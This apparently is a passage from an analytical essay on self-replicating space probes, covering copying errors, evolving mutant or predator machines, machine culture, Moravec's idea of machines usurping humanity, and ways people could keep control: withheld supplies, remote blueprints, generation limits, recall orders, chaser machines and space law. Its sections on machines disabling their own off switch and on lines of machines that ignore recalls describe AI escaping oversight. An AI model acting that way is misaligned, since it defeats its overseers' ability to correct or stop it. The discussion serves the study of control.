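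Freitas's own design would leave an obvious trace. To build one probe, the factory would dig a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. He suggested the factory could use Himalia, a moon of Jupiter about 150 kilometres across. In the best picture of Himalia, taken by the Cassini spacecraft in 2000, the moon is only a few pixels wide, too small to show such a pit. The Moon is a much better place to look, because NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed nearly all of it in enough detail to show the Apollo landers.

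Smaller mines would be harder to recognise, particularly after a billion years of impacts. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery concludes that traces of work on asteroids would be difficult to tell from the effects of natural processes. *Self replicating probes in SETI* suggests looking for unusual amounts of certain clays left over from chemical processing, but water also turns rock into clay naturally.

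Ellery thinks that probes would prefer to manufacture on the Moon, where they could build nuclear reactors fueled by local thorium. A reactor gradually turns its fuel into other elements, including neodymium and barium, so the buried waste would have different ratios of thorium to these elements than ordinary lunar rock. Such evidence can last for billions of years. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly too little of the type that reactors use, and worked out that the deposit had acted as a natural reactor about 2 billion years ago. A similar trace on the Moon would therefore not prove that anyone built a reactor, although a natural one is unlikely in the Moon's dry rock.

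He also proposes that probes might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the materials they took, perhaps a universal constructor. Only a species with advanced technology could find and reach it. This is guesswork about motives, but a survey that drilled for ore could look for both the gift and the reactor waste at little extra cost.

A search that finds nothing would rule out only visits that leave the kinds of traces it looked for. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, notes that such a result could mean that few civilisations choose to build self-replicating probes, or that the probes are harder and more expensive to build than people expect. A single confirmed find would show that somebody could build a machine that crossed interstellar space. To show that the machine could also copy itself, investigators would have to find its factory, a second probe built from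 local material, or a blueprint they could read.

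## Copying errors, evolution and what a machine culture would pass on

A line of probes that crossed the galaxy in hops of 10 light years would go through about 10,000 generations, and the last machine could differ from the first. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the blueprint. A worn gauge might make every part slightly too large, including the parts of the next gauge. An AI in charge of a factory could also change the design on purpose. If an altered machine copied itself faster than the others, its descendants would become more common.

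### Errors in the blueprint

Accidental changes to the blueprint are the easiest to prevent, because the blueprint is digital. Suppose it has 10¹² bits, about 125 gigabytes, and the copier gets one bit wrong for every 10¹⁵ it copies. Each copy then adds 0.001 errors on average, so a lineage accumulates about ten errors over 10,000 generations.

Now suppose that each machine carries three copies, compares them bit by bit before it reproduces, and keeps the value that at least two of them share. An error gets through only if the same bit is wrong in two copies. If p is the chance that one copy has a given bit wrong, and errors in different copies are independent, the chance of this is about 3p². Over N bits and G generations, the expected number of errors is

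3p²NG = 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)² × 10¹² × 10⁴ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

Voting also corrects errors from much less accurate copiers. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give one error in a million bits as typical of spacecraft communications, and say that space systems routinely achieve one in a billion.

| Errors per bit copied | Errors after 10,000 generations, single copy | Errors after 10,000 generations, three copies with voting |
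|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 10 billion | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 10 million | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The machines have to vote in every generation. If they copied the three blueprints separately and compared them only at the end, errors would build up in each one, and the last figure in the table would be 10,000 times higher.

Three copies need three times the storage, but engineers can protect data well with less. The Reed–Solomon code that spacecraft use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, an increase of about 14 percent, and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. Ellery and Eiben would combine several layers of such codes with perhaps five copies of the blueprint, as the Space Shuttle had five main computers.

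A result as small as 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ mostly means that some other kind of failure will happen first. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies that share a cause of failure can all fail together. If a fault altered all three copies in the same way once in a million generations, a line of 10,000 generations would have a 1 percent chance of experiencing it. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after launch because its main and backup navigation computers ran the same software, which failed in both within a tenth of a second of each other.

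The checker can also be faulty. Each machine builds its own checking circuits, and a bad one could let errors through or replace correct bits with wrong ones. Voting also doesn't help if the original designers made a mistake, since all three copies contain it.

### Worn tools and error catastrophe

Self-replicating machines could deteriorate even with a perfect blueprint. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that inaccurate tools would make less accurate tools until the probes could no longer reproduce, "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

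Kowald, who works on ageing, takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, are partly made of protein themselves, so they also build the parts of new ribosomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that their mistakes might therefore lead to more mistakes. Later mathematical models showed that the outcome depends on a threshold of accuracy. Below it, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the one before until the cell can't make working proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

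A simple equation shows why there can be a threshold. Let eₙ be the error in the tools of generation n, a the share of it that they pass on to the next generation's tools, and b the new error that each generation adds:

eₙ₊₁ = a·eₙ + b

Suppose each machine's error is a times its parent's error, plus a new error b of 1 micrometre that always goes in the same direction. If a is 0.5, the error levels off at 2 micrometres. If a is 1, it reaches 100 micrometres after 100 generations. If a is 1.1, it reaches nearly 14 centimetres after the same number of generations.

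This is an exception to von Neumann's rule that offspring do not inherit damage to the parent's body. Freitas and Merkle similarly warn that a change in a lever arm could become heritable information that "bypasses the manufacturing instruction streams", so checking the blueprint would not reveal the change.

Kowald illustrates the effect with what he calls a toy model. The probe's condition S falls by a fixed proportion each generation, and the time T needed to build a copy rises as S approaches a level S_d at which copying stops:

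S(n) = qⁿ and T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

He assumes that each generation loses 5 percent of its function (q = 0.95), that copying stops at 10 percent (S_d = 0.1) and that the first copy takes 500 years (k = 425). Stars are 5 light years apart, and the probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. The line dies out after about 45 generations, no more than 225 light years from home. Without copying errors, it would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

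The model cannot show that this would happen, because any q below 1 eventually leads to collapse. Kowald agrees that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to build one. Quality control takes time and extra machinery, which the probe must also copy. Designers who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have a smaller probe that soon reports from nearby stars than one that can still reproduce after 10,000 generations.

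Ellery replies in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that codes can protect the blueprint, and that precise measurement and calibration can protect the manufacturing. Calibration is what addresses Kowald's argument. If each gauge is a copy of its parent's gauge, a is close to 1. But a machine can instead measure length against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Physicists defined the metre with krypton light from 1960 to 1983. If every generation measured length this way, each machine would inherit almost none of its parent's errors in length. Other properties, such as the strength of a weld, have no such convenient standard, so the factory would have to break samples to test them.

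The argument about motives is weaker than the one about tools. Kowald sketches a curve on which the fastest probe falls below the accuracy threshold, but he has no data on where that threshold lies. Bacteria can copy themselves in 20 minutes and stay above their own threshold. Error catastrophe is a serious engineering problem, but, like deliberate restraint, it would explain the missing probes only if every civilisation made the same choice.

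### When variants compete

Most changes to a blueprint would break the machine or have no effect. Natural selection starts when a change affects how many copies a machine leaves. Suppose one machine in a million has a change that lets it leave 1 percent more copies per generation than the others. Its descendants would be as numerous as the others after about 1,400 generations, or after about 145 if the advantage were 10 percent.

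A machine that spreads more successfully is not necessarily more useful to its builders. A probe that skipped its scientific survey and started copying at once would reach the next free star first. Its descendants would take over the frontier, even though its builders would consider it broken.

Barricelli's computer experiments in the 1950s produced both improvement and decay of this kind. As *From Idea to Reality* recounts, his self-copying numbers turned into different numbers when they collided. They adapted but never became more than plain numbers. He then changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. By 1960 he had rival groups play a simple game for contested squares. In several runs their play improved over the generations,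 but in at least one a parasite evolved and stopped its host from improving.

Later work used patterns on a grid of cells. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews 25 years of this work, starting with evoloops, which are loops that copy themselves and can mutate when they collide. Small evoloops usually displaced large ones because they copied themselves faster.

The worst fear about self-replicating probes is a mutant that consumes the galaxy or the other probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) compares such a mutant to a cancer and notes that it might destroy what the original probe was looking for. The astronomers Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutants might hunt normal probes for their materials and so slow the exploration of the galaxy.

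Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answers that the hunters could not catch up. Normal probes fly outwards at full speed and stop only to copy themselves, and the hunters would have to stop to copy themselves too. A hunter that copied itself less often might overtake the probes in one direction, but those flying in other directions would carry on. This argument is convincing for probes at the frontier, but it doesn't apply to factories that stay behind.

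Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model predator probes and their prey the way biologists model foxes and rabbits. In the basic model, both populations rise and fall in cycles and neither dies out, so Ellery argues that predators would not explain the missing probes either. However, this model assumes that predators and prey mix freely, which poorly describes machines separated by light years.

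Chen, Ni and Ong also consider how a mutant might arise. Probes need to recognise each other so that they do not mine one another for metal. If recognition required an exact match, other probes could mine one that had even the smallest harmless change, so the designers might allow a margin. But the recognition code can mutate too. If the same part of the program also controls what a probe treats as raw material, a single error could turn it into a predator. Chen, Ni and Ong discuss a code that shuts down mutants, but this code might itself mutate and only shorten the mutant's life.

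Wiley thinks mutants would be extremely rare. To fill the galaxy, probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times, whereas one person's cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. Many people never get cancer, so he puts the risk for the whole galaxy at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, even without any engineering. That assumes a probe copies itself as reliably as a human cell, which is the product of billions of years of evolution. The worked example gives a better reason for optimism. At one error per 10¹⁵ bits, 100 billion copies would include about 100 million with a new error. With voting, the chance of even one such copy would be about 3 in 10 million, if the faults were independent.

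### Ellery and Eiben on whether to allow it

Freitas and Merkle favour replicators that cannot evolve. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who asks whether anyone has checked a design for likely mutations that would produce a different working machine.

Such a design may be possible, because something can copy itself without being able to evolve. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida, a virtual world where short computer programs compete to copy themselves. A program cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from reproducing. An engineer might deliberately make a blueprint equally brittle, but then any error that got past the codes would end that line of descent.

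Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, has also proposed letting robots evolve under supervision. In his EvoSphere, a single production centre would build new robots by combining their parents' designs. The new robots would learn to control their bodies in a nursery, and those that did their jobs well could have offspring. People could end the experiment by closing the centre. But because all production would depend on the centre, the robots would lack the main attraction of a replicator, exponential growth.

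For the lunar factory, Ellery and Eiben therefore recommend against evolution. They would also fix the connection strengths in the machines' neural networks so that the machines could not learn while working. The machines could receive radio messages but not send them to each other. Ellery and Eiben admit that printed analogue circuits never come out quite identical, so each network needs some adjustment after manufacture, and a circuit that can adjust itself can also learn.

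They consider milder options, such as building in knowledge to steer what the machines learn, but are sceptical because "partial control is no control" and may give people a false sense of safety. That claim seems too strong for copying errors, where partial protection reduced ten expected errors to practically none. The warning fits learning better, because nobody can calculate how far a learning machine will drift.

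### From copying to culture

Machines with fixed networks and no way to communicate with each other could fill the galaxy without having a culture. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) describes the steps that led from genes to human culture. Genetic evolution needs a new body for each experiment, while an animal that learns can try many things with the same body. Once animals could pass on discoveries by example, and later through language, those discoveries no longer died with the discoverer. Foresight let people reject bad ideas before trying them, and writing and computers made the process faster.

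The same steps could occur in a lunar factory where a digging robot finds a better way to loosen packed soil. If the robot breaks down and its method is lost, the factory has had some learning but no culture. If the robot teaches the method to others, the factory has a tradition, though perhaps only a fixed one. Improvements accumulate when later robots refine the method they were taught. A shared record of what failed, and why, would save them from repeating old experiments.

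Machines could teach each other much faster than people can. Training a welder takes years, but a robot could copy its settings to another robot of the same kind in seconds. It could also write the new skill into the blueprint so that its offspring would have it from the start, which animals cannot do with their genes. Heredity would then be a form of teaching. The error-correcting codes that catch accidental changes to the blueprint would preserve a bad deliberate change as reliably as a good one.

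Easy copying could also make a machine culture too uniform. If every digger immediately adopts the best known method, none will be left to try methods that look worse at first but turn out to be better. The machines would have to keep some variety on purpose.

Records can outlive the ability to use them. Archaeologists can exactly copy the Linear A signs on clay tablets from ancient Crete, but nobody understands the language. Machines that had changed their software for thousands of years might likewise be unable to read their own archives unless they had also preserved the programs for reading them.

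Tesla plans to have thousands of Optimus robots practise tasks, which would give the robots a shared set of skills. But people choose the tasks and decide which software to install, so these skills are a product of Tesla's engineering rather than of the robots' own culture.

### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and that this was something to hope for. People already keep much of their culture outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers, and each year machines do more to maintain it. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture would no longer need human biology and would pass from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and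 that genes made of DNA or similar molecules later replaced them.

Moravec accepted that this would end human control, and wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He found the prospect of a long life spent listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk disappointing, so he proposed that people move their minds into machines. The idea still has followers. In The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), an AI researcher describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

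His forecasts were better for computers than for robots. He estimated that the brain does the work of 10 trillion computer instructions per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over 20 years and personal computers in 40. Both reached it sooner than he expected. But he thought general-purpose robots might be possible by about 2000, and Tesla was still struggling with the hands of its Optimus robot in 2026. So far, machines have taken over much more of the work of storing and using knowledge than of maintaining themselves.

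The historian of science Steven Dick applied similar reasoning to other civilisations. His "Intelligence Principle", as Ellery summarises it, is that a technical culture will evolve to increase its knowledge. Long-lived species would then tend to move from biological to machine intelligence. Dick concluded that we may live in a postbiological universe, in which most intelligence is artificial.

The strength of Dick's argument is its timescale. If a civilisation builds thinking machines within 1,000 years of inventing radio and lasts a million years, it has them for 99.9 percent of that time. Ellery cites an estimate that the median age of civilisations is 1.7 billion years, though nobody has observed any besides our own. But a civilisation could have such machines without being replaced by them, so Dick has to assume that some group will always choose more intelligence over staying as it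 is, and that this group will come to dominate.

Ellery thinks self-replicating probes are an obvious vehicle for this kind of culture because they could gather knowledge from the whole galaxy. He rejects the suggestion that machine civilisations would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where computers might run more efficiently. His reason is that a machine can radiate heat into deep space from anywhere.

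### Would anything human survive?

Moravec's critics doubted that the culture the machines carried on would be worth having. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought Moravec's book was dangerous. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed it in 1990, did not believe that running a program could be enough to produce a conscious mind.

Survival could mean that machines keep human records, that they share human values or that they have experiences. They might do any of these without the others. A probe could carry every poem ever written and treat the poems only as data to protect. Other machines might have rich experiences but share no human values.

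Values are hard to pass on to machines because people learn them partly through having bodies, growing up among others and knowing that they will die. A machine could learn from books what people say about grief without having a reason to grieve. Moravec expected robots to acquire something like kindness by design. A robot that could model the feelings of the people around it might send itself a "trouble" signal whenever the model showed distress, and so learn not to cause it. That could work in a home, but among machines that competed to copy themselves for thousands of generations with no people around, kindness would survive only if it helped them reproduce or barely hindered them.

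Whether the machines would experience anything is an older and more difficult question. Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in a robot's internal model of the world, and believed it would develop into consciousness like ours. He had no test for this, and there is still none that most researchers accept. A machine trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If the probes built such a society, it would be misleading to call them our descendants, however much of our culture they preserved.

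### Two hundred years for an answer

Suppose the machines do have a culture and all the colonies start with the same one. A colony that sends a question to another 100 light years away must wait 200 years for the answer. If each colony revises its design once a year, the one that asked will have made 200 changes by the time the answer arrives, and the one that answered will have made 100 since sending it. Even excellent advice may by then no longer fit any machine that either colony uses.

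More than 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years of the Sun, so this could happen in a region that is tiny compared with the galaxy. A message and its reply would take about 200,000 years to travel between opposite edges of the galaxy. The delay would seem even longer to machines that thought faster than people. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, a 2.6-second exchange between the Earth and the Moon would seem to last 43 minutes.

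Each colony could still broadcast its discoveries continuously, and the others would receive them a century late. This would keep a common stock of knowledge, but it would not let the colonies settle a dispute, agree on a new standard or stop one of them from doing something dangerous. They could stay united by making no change until everyone had agreed, but then each decision would take centuries, and a colony that ignored the rule would advance faster than the others.

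Ellery, citing Wiley, accepts that limited travel between colonies could isolate them culturally, but he does not think this would stop them from spreading. Human history has a small example in the Norse settlers who reached Iceland in the ninth century. They kept some contact with Norway, but Icelanders and Norwegians today cannot easily understand each other's speech, mainly because the language changed more in Norway. A distant colony might likewise preserve the original culture better than its home world does.

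### Why the same aims can lead to different behaviour

Perfect copying could hold a machine culture together, but it would also preserve its designers' mistakes. If every probe carries an order to leave living planets alone, and error-correcting codes protect that order, the ten-thousandth generation will have exactly the same wording as the first. If the designers defined life only in terms of water and carbon, every probe would be free to mine a planet with some other kind of life, and no copying error would ever correct the definition.

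The probes also have to interpret their orders. Suppose two identical probes learn from experience what counts as a living planet. One spends centuries among icy moons with life under the surface, and the other finds only bare rock. They may then classify the same doubtful planet differently, even though neither has an error in its orders.

Some writers on AI hope to avoid this by storing a machine's goals in a separate file that learning cannot alter. Error-correcting codes and spare copies could then preserve the goals for as long as the hardware lasted. Today's neural networks have no such file. Whatever goals a network has are spread through the same numbers as its skills, so further training can change both.

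Designers could reset every new machine to the original software. Drift would then last only one generation, but each generation would have to learn everything again. If offspring inherited all that their parents had learned, both skills and differences between colonies would accumulate. As a compromise, designers could let machines pass on only changes that satisfied a fixed set of tests, which would be copied exactly in every generation. The machines could then improve anything except the tests, which would cover only the dangers designers had thought of.

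## What people could still control

Since fixed tests in the blueprint could miss a danger, people would also want ways to stop the machines later. They could withhold parts, keep the blueprint to themselves, limit the number of generations, send orders, or send other machines. How well each method works depends on how far away the machines are and how much they can do without help.

### Withholding supplies

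A factory that needs vitamins, meaning supplies it can't make itself, stops copying itself when the deliveries stop. Ellery and Eiben propose making a lunar factory depend on a central store for these supplies. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, calls two versions of this plan the salt and tunicose contingencies. The second name apparently combines tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, all scarce in lunar soil.

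This would stop growth long before it stopped the machines. If a tenth of the imported parts fail each year, more than half still work after six years, and robots could salvage others from broken machines. A stockpile would delay the effect further, so the owner would have to keep deliveries small and frequent, but then one failed rocket could idle the whole industry.

People lose this control once the machines find a substitute or another supplier. Engineers would be trying to eliminate vitamins anyway to save freight. Ellery accepts that the method would not work for an interstellar probe. A fixed stock of chips, as in Borgue and Hein's design, would limit how many copies a probe could make, but people would have to choose the size of the stock before launch.

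### Keeping the blueprint on Earth

Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* with Freitas, proposed a "broadcast architecture" for molecular machines. Each machine has a receiver and just enough electronics to carry out simple instructions as they arrive. A central computer holds the blueprint and sends it one step at a time, so copying stops when the transmission stops. One signal can direct any number of identical machines, and each is simpler because it does not store the blueprint.

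The amount of data would not stop people from sending a factory's description to the Moon. In 2013 NASA tested a laser link that sent 20 million bits a second from the Earth to a spacecraft in lunar orbit. At that rate, the 272 billion bits that describe the NASA team's factory would take under four hours to send.

Delay is a bigger problem. The factory has a million parts. If the machines made them one at a time and checked with Earth once for each part, the waiting would add up to about 30 days on the Moon, about 48 years on Mars at its average distance, and more than 8 million years at the nearest star. People could send instructions in larger batches, but each batch would give the machines more of the blueprint to keep.

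A machine with enough memory could record the instructions and replay them. A capable AI might not need a recording, because it could measure the factory's parts and write its own blueprint. Anyone who stole the codes and built a transmitter could also direct the machines.

Foresight, an institute that promotes nanotechnology, argues in *Self-replicating machines and risk* that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging whether machines might run away or be hijacked. That seems right, because a machine that copies itself only while someone dictates each step is less likely to run away than an AI that cannot yet copy itself but can design its own factory.

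### A limit on generations

Ellery proposes limiting how many times self-replicating machines can copy themselves, using a mechanical version of the telomeres that limit cell division. Telomeres are caps of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. They shorten each time a cell divides, and human cells in a laboratory dish stop dividing after about 50 divisions. The machine's blueprint would be in magnetic core memory, an old type of computer memory made of small magnetic rings, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before each round of copying, the machine would physically remove one memory cell from its tail, then build offspring with tails of the same reduced length. A machine with no tail left could not reproduce.

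If each machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

because the parents survive. With two copies each, 13 generations give 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines. With one copy each, it takes 20 or 21 generations to reach a similar number.

Making one copy at a time is slower but safer. A machine that makes two copies per round needs a second counter to stop it after the second. If that counter sticks, the machine keeps building and never returns to the step that shortens its tail, so the tail no longer limits the population. Ellery compares the stuck counter to cancer. Most cancer cells escape their natural limit by rebuilding their telomeres.

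As a last defence, if the machine tried to make a third copy, it would release a computer virus stored in its memory. The virus could set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero, but the networks are printed circuits, and metal whiskers might grow across the gaps. Ellery therefore prefers a virus that turns each network into a kind of quine, which outputs its own connection strengths and is no longer useful for its original task.

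The counters would have to be extremely reliable. If one copy in a million had a faulty counter, a population limited to 1.6 million would contain one or two such machines on average. They would keep multiplying after the rest had stopped.

A limit on generations suits factories better than probes. For colonising the galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 generations, which he says would produce 424 billion machines. His formula gives 3^24, or about 282 billion. That would still be enough for every star in the galaxy, but if each generation travelled 10 light years, the last would be at most 240 light years from home. Probes would need about 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy, and a limit that high would not restrain the population.

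Core memory is also bulky. Ellery gives 2.5 million bits per cubic metre for the denser of two old types, so storing the description of the NASA team's factory would take a cube of memory nearly 48 metres on each side. A simpler factory would need a shorter description, and modern manufacturing might make the memory denser.

The NASA team had thought of cruder limits. Machines that became too crowded might become unable to reproduce, shut down, report to a central plant for dismantling or even fight each other. Freitas and Gilbreath preferred a method that preserved the materials and information the machines had accumulated.

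### Orders from a distance

*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes three levels of control for a self-replicating factory: autonomous, external and intelligent. Orders from Earth are a form of external control and work only if the factory's own controls carry them out.

A signal will overtake any probe in the galaxy because probes travel slower than light, though it takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star. If a probe flies at a fraction v of the speed of light and people send an order D years after launch, the order arrives D / (1 − v) years after launch. If the probe flies at a tenth of the speed of light, a recall sent in year 50 reaches it in about year 56, and the senders could not receive a reply until about year 61.

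If the probe had stopped at the nearest star, it would have arrived in year 42 and received the recall in year 54. By then, Freitas's factory, which takes 1,000 years to launch its first probe, would barely have started. A recall would also overtake a whole line of probes, because if each hop of 10 light years takes 600 years, the frontier advances at only a sixtieth of light speed.

The machines are therefore likely to stop obeying orders before they are out of reach. For an order to work, they would have to be listening, recognise the sender and act on it. The senders would have to keep a code secret for decades or centuries, and every generation of machines would have to inherit a working receiver. Freitas and Gilbreath also want the machines to resist corrupting commands from each other and from outside. A machine that is good at rejecting false orders might reject a real one that arrived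 garbled or in an outdated code.

A recall would also favour machines that ignored it. Suppose that 1 factory in 1,000 fails to shut down when ordered, and that its descendants inherit the fault. If their number doubles every year, there will be as many factories as before in about ten years, and a second recall will have no effect.

Requiring permission for each copy would be safer. If a machine needed a new code from Earth each time it reproduced, a broken receiver would stop it from reproducing instead of putting it beyond human control. But if the transmitter failed, or a government stopped paying for it, all the working machines would stop reproducing too.

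### The NASA team on pulling the plug

The NASA team asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that a machine probably could not do this unless it could form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. The team did not know whether these four abilities would be enough.

A self-replicating factory run by AI would have most of these abilities by design, because it would have to inspect, repair and build its own machines. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so automatic programming is no longer distant either. Designers could hide the switch from the AI, but then the factory could not repair or copy it. They might do better to make the switch a vitamin that people install in each new factory.

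People might also be unwilling to use the switch. The team asked whether anyone could unplug all the computers of 1980, or the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. It thought undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. If the Earth came to rely on lunar factories, shutting them down might do more harm than leaving them on.

The team also expected social behaviour to evolve among the machines. Those that helped their own kind would leave more copies, so a machine would benefit from recognising its relatives. Others could then imitate the signs of kinship to get repairs and materials, or to come close enough to dismantle their victims. Machines that detected the deception would spread in turn. Where machines lived long and often met the same neighbours, they might also evolve to help unrelated machines that returned the favour. The team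 wondered whether people would still have the right to command machines that had become so much like us.

Freitas and Gilbreath's report leaves the outcome open. People might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, or the two might live apart or form a partnership. The team found partnership the most exciting possibility and imagined people living in habitats that copied themselves whenever they became full, so that no single disaster could kill everyone.

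### Sending other machines

People could send a faster machine after a runaway probe. If the chaser flies at speed w and leaves D years after a probe that flies at speed v, it catches the probe Dw / (w − v) years after the probe's launch. A chaser that is twice as fast therefore catches the probe 2D years after the probe's launch. In the table, the probe flies at a tenth of light speed without stopping, and people react after 50 years.

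| What people send | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years from the probe's launch to contact | Distance from home, light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio recall | 1 | 56 | 5.6 |
| Fast chaser | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| Medium chaser | 0.15 | 150 | 15 |
| Slow chaser | 0.11 | 550 | 55 |

The chaser catches up sooner if the probe stops. The fast chaser would reach the nearest star 29 years after the probe, in year 71. That would be early enough to stop a factory like Freitas's. But a factory that doubled every year could have grown more than 500-million-fold by then, making it too large for one chaser to stop.

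Chasers that copied themselves could hunt a large population, but they would be self-replicating machines too. Two models give some idea of what might happen, although the hunters in these models are mutant probes, not machines that people send.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated 500 stars with probes travelling between them. The hunters can reproduce only by consuming other probes. Apart from travel, the populations at each star follow

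dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − cRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

R is the number of prey, P the number of hunters and K the most prey the star can support. The prey multiply at rate b, the hunters die at rate m, and c and e set how much each meeting reduces the number of prey and increases the number of hunters. The number of hunters holds steady when R = m/e. With fewer prey than that, hunters die faster than they reproduce, so the prey can recover.

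With Forgan's standard values, each star ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 hunters. That is 95 percent fewer prey than the 20,000 each star could support, but the hunters don't clear them from any star. When Forgan varied conditions from star to star, the numbers kept rising and falling over millions of years. He concluded that predation would not explain why we see no probes. Predation would also be a poor method of control, because the surviving prey could multiply again if the hunters failed.

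*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* reaches a different result for hunters that can also use raw material. Chen, Ni and Ong consider this more realistic, because a mutation that made a probe hunt would probably not also stop it from mining. These hunters multiply even without prey, and eventually consume the original probes faster than the originals can reproduce. The original probes die out, and the hunters then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

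To wipe out a runaway line, people would therefore probably need hunters that could keep working without prey, and then a way to stop the hunters. Hunters that could not copy themselves would avoid this problem, but people would have to build enough of them. Wiley points out that the hunters would have to destroy probes almost as fast as the probes reproduced to slow the probes' growth noticeably.

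### What space law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, makes each state responsible for what its government and its companies do in space. A company needs its state's authorisation and "continuing supervision". States must also avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, and must consult other states before doing anything that might seriously interfere with those states' activities.

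The treaty does not forbid self-replicating machines, but it requires states to supervise companies' probes. A state cannot supervise a probe that no longer obeys orders, so it would arguably break the treaty when it lost control, and perhaps earlier, when it approved the launch.

Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage it does on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, the state pays only if it was at fault. It is unclear how this applies to copies, because liability falls on a launching state and a factory made of lunar rock was never launched. The Outer Space Treaty protects the ownership of objects that people build on another world, so the owner of the seed would probably own its offspring.

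States have settled a claim for damage from space before. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Such a payment would be a poor remedy for self-replicating debris, which could keep copying itself after the claim was settled.

NASA's *Space Resources* (1992) discusses how to interpret the treaties for mining on the Moon and asteroids. The Outer Space Treaty bans claims to territory but does not specify who owns extracted ore. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws that let companies keep what they extract. The Outer Space Treaty also lets states visit each other's installations on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return. If inspectors could get there, they could check whether a factory's limits were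 still in place.

### Competition and restraint

Some recent proposals aim to set rules before such an industry exists. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list space governance among the problems that need early attention. Cotra's proposed map of the jobs that AI still needs people to do could serve as a warning system. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery argues that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI, but its designers must restrict the AI's wider abilities so it cannot do harm.

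Binder expects rules to slow a self-expanding industry but thinks stopping one would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would get the factories and the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Countries would always be tempted to allow them, because any country that did would be vastly richer within a few years. Ellery also thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to give up such useful machines.

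An agreement to grow slowly would face the same pressure, which Binder also discussed with Moorhouse. On Binder's figures, if two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be four times as large as the second after five years.

But exponential growth from a small start gives other countries time to react. If a country with 1 percent of the world's industry doubled its output every year while the rest of the world's output stayed the same, it would take between six and seven years to catch up with the rest combined. Binder's calculation of the transition suggests a slower start. The new mines and power stations would be visible from space, and the other countries would be much stronger for the first few years.

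The country would also need imports. Binder writes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but its most advanced chips would still depend on ASML's lithography machines. From 2019 the Dutch government refused to let ASML sell them to China. China then spent heavily on developing its own, so such restrictions may only delay a country's access to the machines.

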